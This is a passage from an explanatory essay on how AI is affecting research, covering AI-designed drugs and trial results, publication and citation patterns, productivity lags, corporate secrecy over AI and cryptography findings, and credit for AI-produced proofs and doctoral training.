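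Drug development is slower still because patients take time to get better or worse. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. It selected the molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months. The results of the first trial designed to look for benefits in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* more than four years later. In that 71-patient trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. These groups were small, so the drug needed larger and longer trials to show that it works.

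AI could also help by finding drugs that fail less often. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a much lower historical average. About 40 percent succeeded in phase II, which tests whether a drug works. That was close to the historical average, but only ten molecules had got that far. If the pattern holds, AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target. This would be useful, but companies would still have to wait years for each trial.

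### What scientists publish with AI

AI seems to benefit individual scientists but may narrow science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI, including older kinds of machine learning, published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-assisted research covered about a 5 percent narrower range of topics, and later papers building on it cited each other 22 percent less.

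Productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably exaggerates its effect. The narrowing is harder to explain this way. AI tools work best where data is already plentiful, which gives scientists a reason to move to established topics. If they do, they may improve known methods quickly but open fewer new fields, where ideas may be easiest to find.

Language models also help people write. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that scientists who appeared to have started using these models posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and social science. Complex writing used to be a sign of a good paper, but AI-assisted papers with more complex writing were less likely to be published in a journal. Editors and reviewers therefore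 have more papers to assess and can no longer rely on complex writing as a quick sign of quality.

About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and actual use is probably much higher. AI use will make paper counts, already an uncertain measure of research, harder to compare with those of earlier decades.

### Productivity and the expected lag

National statistics show no acceleration in growth attributable to research done by AI. American output per hour has grown faster since 2019, at 2.2 percent a year, but the faster growth began well before AI could do much research. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth to be slower in 2026 than in 2025.

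Even a real effect on growth would be hard to see at this stage. Suppose AI doubled the output of a tenth of all research and did nothing for the rest. Total research effort would rise by 10 percent, and technology growth of 1.5 percent a year would become 1.65 percent. Quarterly growth in American output per hour swings by several percentage points, so statisticians would need many years of data to detect the difference.

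Given the usual lags, there is also little reason to expect results yet. With the delays that Jones and Summers use, a product that AI helped develop in 2026 would affect productivity around 2029, and the theorems from that autumn would affect it in the mid-2040s. Software can spread faster than machinery, so a useful new algorithm might have an effect much sooner. Changes that require companies to reorganize could take longer, as the switch to electric motors did.

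The lack of an acceleration so far is therefore weak evidence against the forecasts of very fast growth. The evidence would become stronger if AI-led research kept expanding and productivity growth had still not risen by the early 2030s. Earlier signs of an acceleration might include cheaper drug development, more successful clinical trials, or faster improvement in chips for the same research spending.

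### Secrecy at AI companies

AI companies publish many of their findings but keep the means of producing them private. OpenAI's October release included summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. Outside mathematicians could build on the theorems but could not use the model, which was the best tool for finding more. OpenAI said it was working toward releasing the model responsibly.

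Companies also keep AI research methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment show. Many companies could use the same training method at once, but a company that reveals a better one gives up some of its lead. If earlier disclosure speeds up later invention, as it did with American patents, this secrecy probably slows AI progress across the industry, at least when competitors cannot quickly rediscover the method. The companies' simultaneous results in mathematics suggest that competitors can sometimes rediscover methods quickly.

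Security has become another reason for withholding research. Willison recounts that Anthropic had publicized cryptographic weaknesses that Claude found in the summer of 2026 with $100,000 of computing. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about new weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

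In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

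There is a strong case for delaying publication when a finding would let attackers break systems before anyone could repair them. But the people who design replacements also need to know the old systems' flaws, and most do not work for an AI company or an intelligence agency. The wartime patent secrecy orders mostly delayed later inventions by a few years. A similar delay in cryptography could be more harmful if attackers have AI models good enough to find the same weaknesses.

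### Credit and the training of researchers

In open science, credit goes to whoever publishes first, and AI makes it easier to be beaten to a result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result because they had heard rumors of an AI proof. OpenAI now lists itself as the author of papers presenting AI proofs, and Anthropic lists Claude. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which says that credit and responsibility should stay with people.

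Tao argues that mathematics should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and improving proofs. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Pavel Etingof and his coauthor Slava Gerovitch, who expect competition over theorems to lose its purpose once theorems are no longer scarce. Giving credit this way would require changes to journals, prizes and university posts, most of which still reward new results.

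AI also creates a problem for research doctorates, which require each student to produce an original finding. Supervisors usually give students a new problem that is not too hard to finish, and an AI model may now solve many such problems in mathematics in a few hours. Students who use the model may learn little, but if they don't use it, someone else may publish the result first. Johannes Schmitt, a coauthor of the Leiden Declaration, has already seen people submit long technical papers outside their specialty that show signs of undeclared AI writing.

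Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, tries to restore some of the lost information by asking contributors how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Universities could similarly rely more on oral examinations. AI could also speed up training, because students can ask it to explain a difficult proof step by step, much as Rubinstein did on a larger scale. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will not finish for several years, so nobody yet knows whether they will become better or worse researchers than their teachers.
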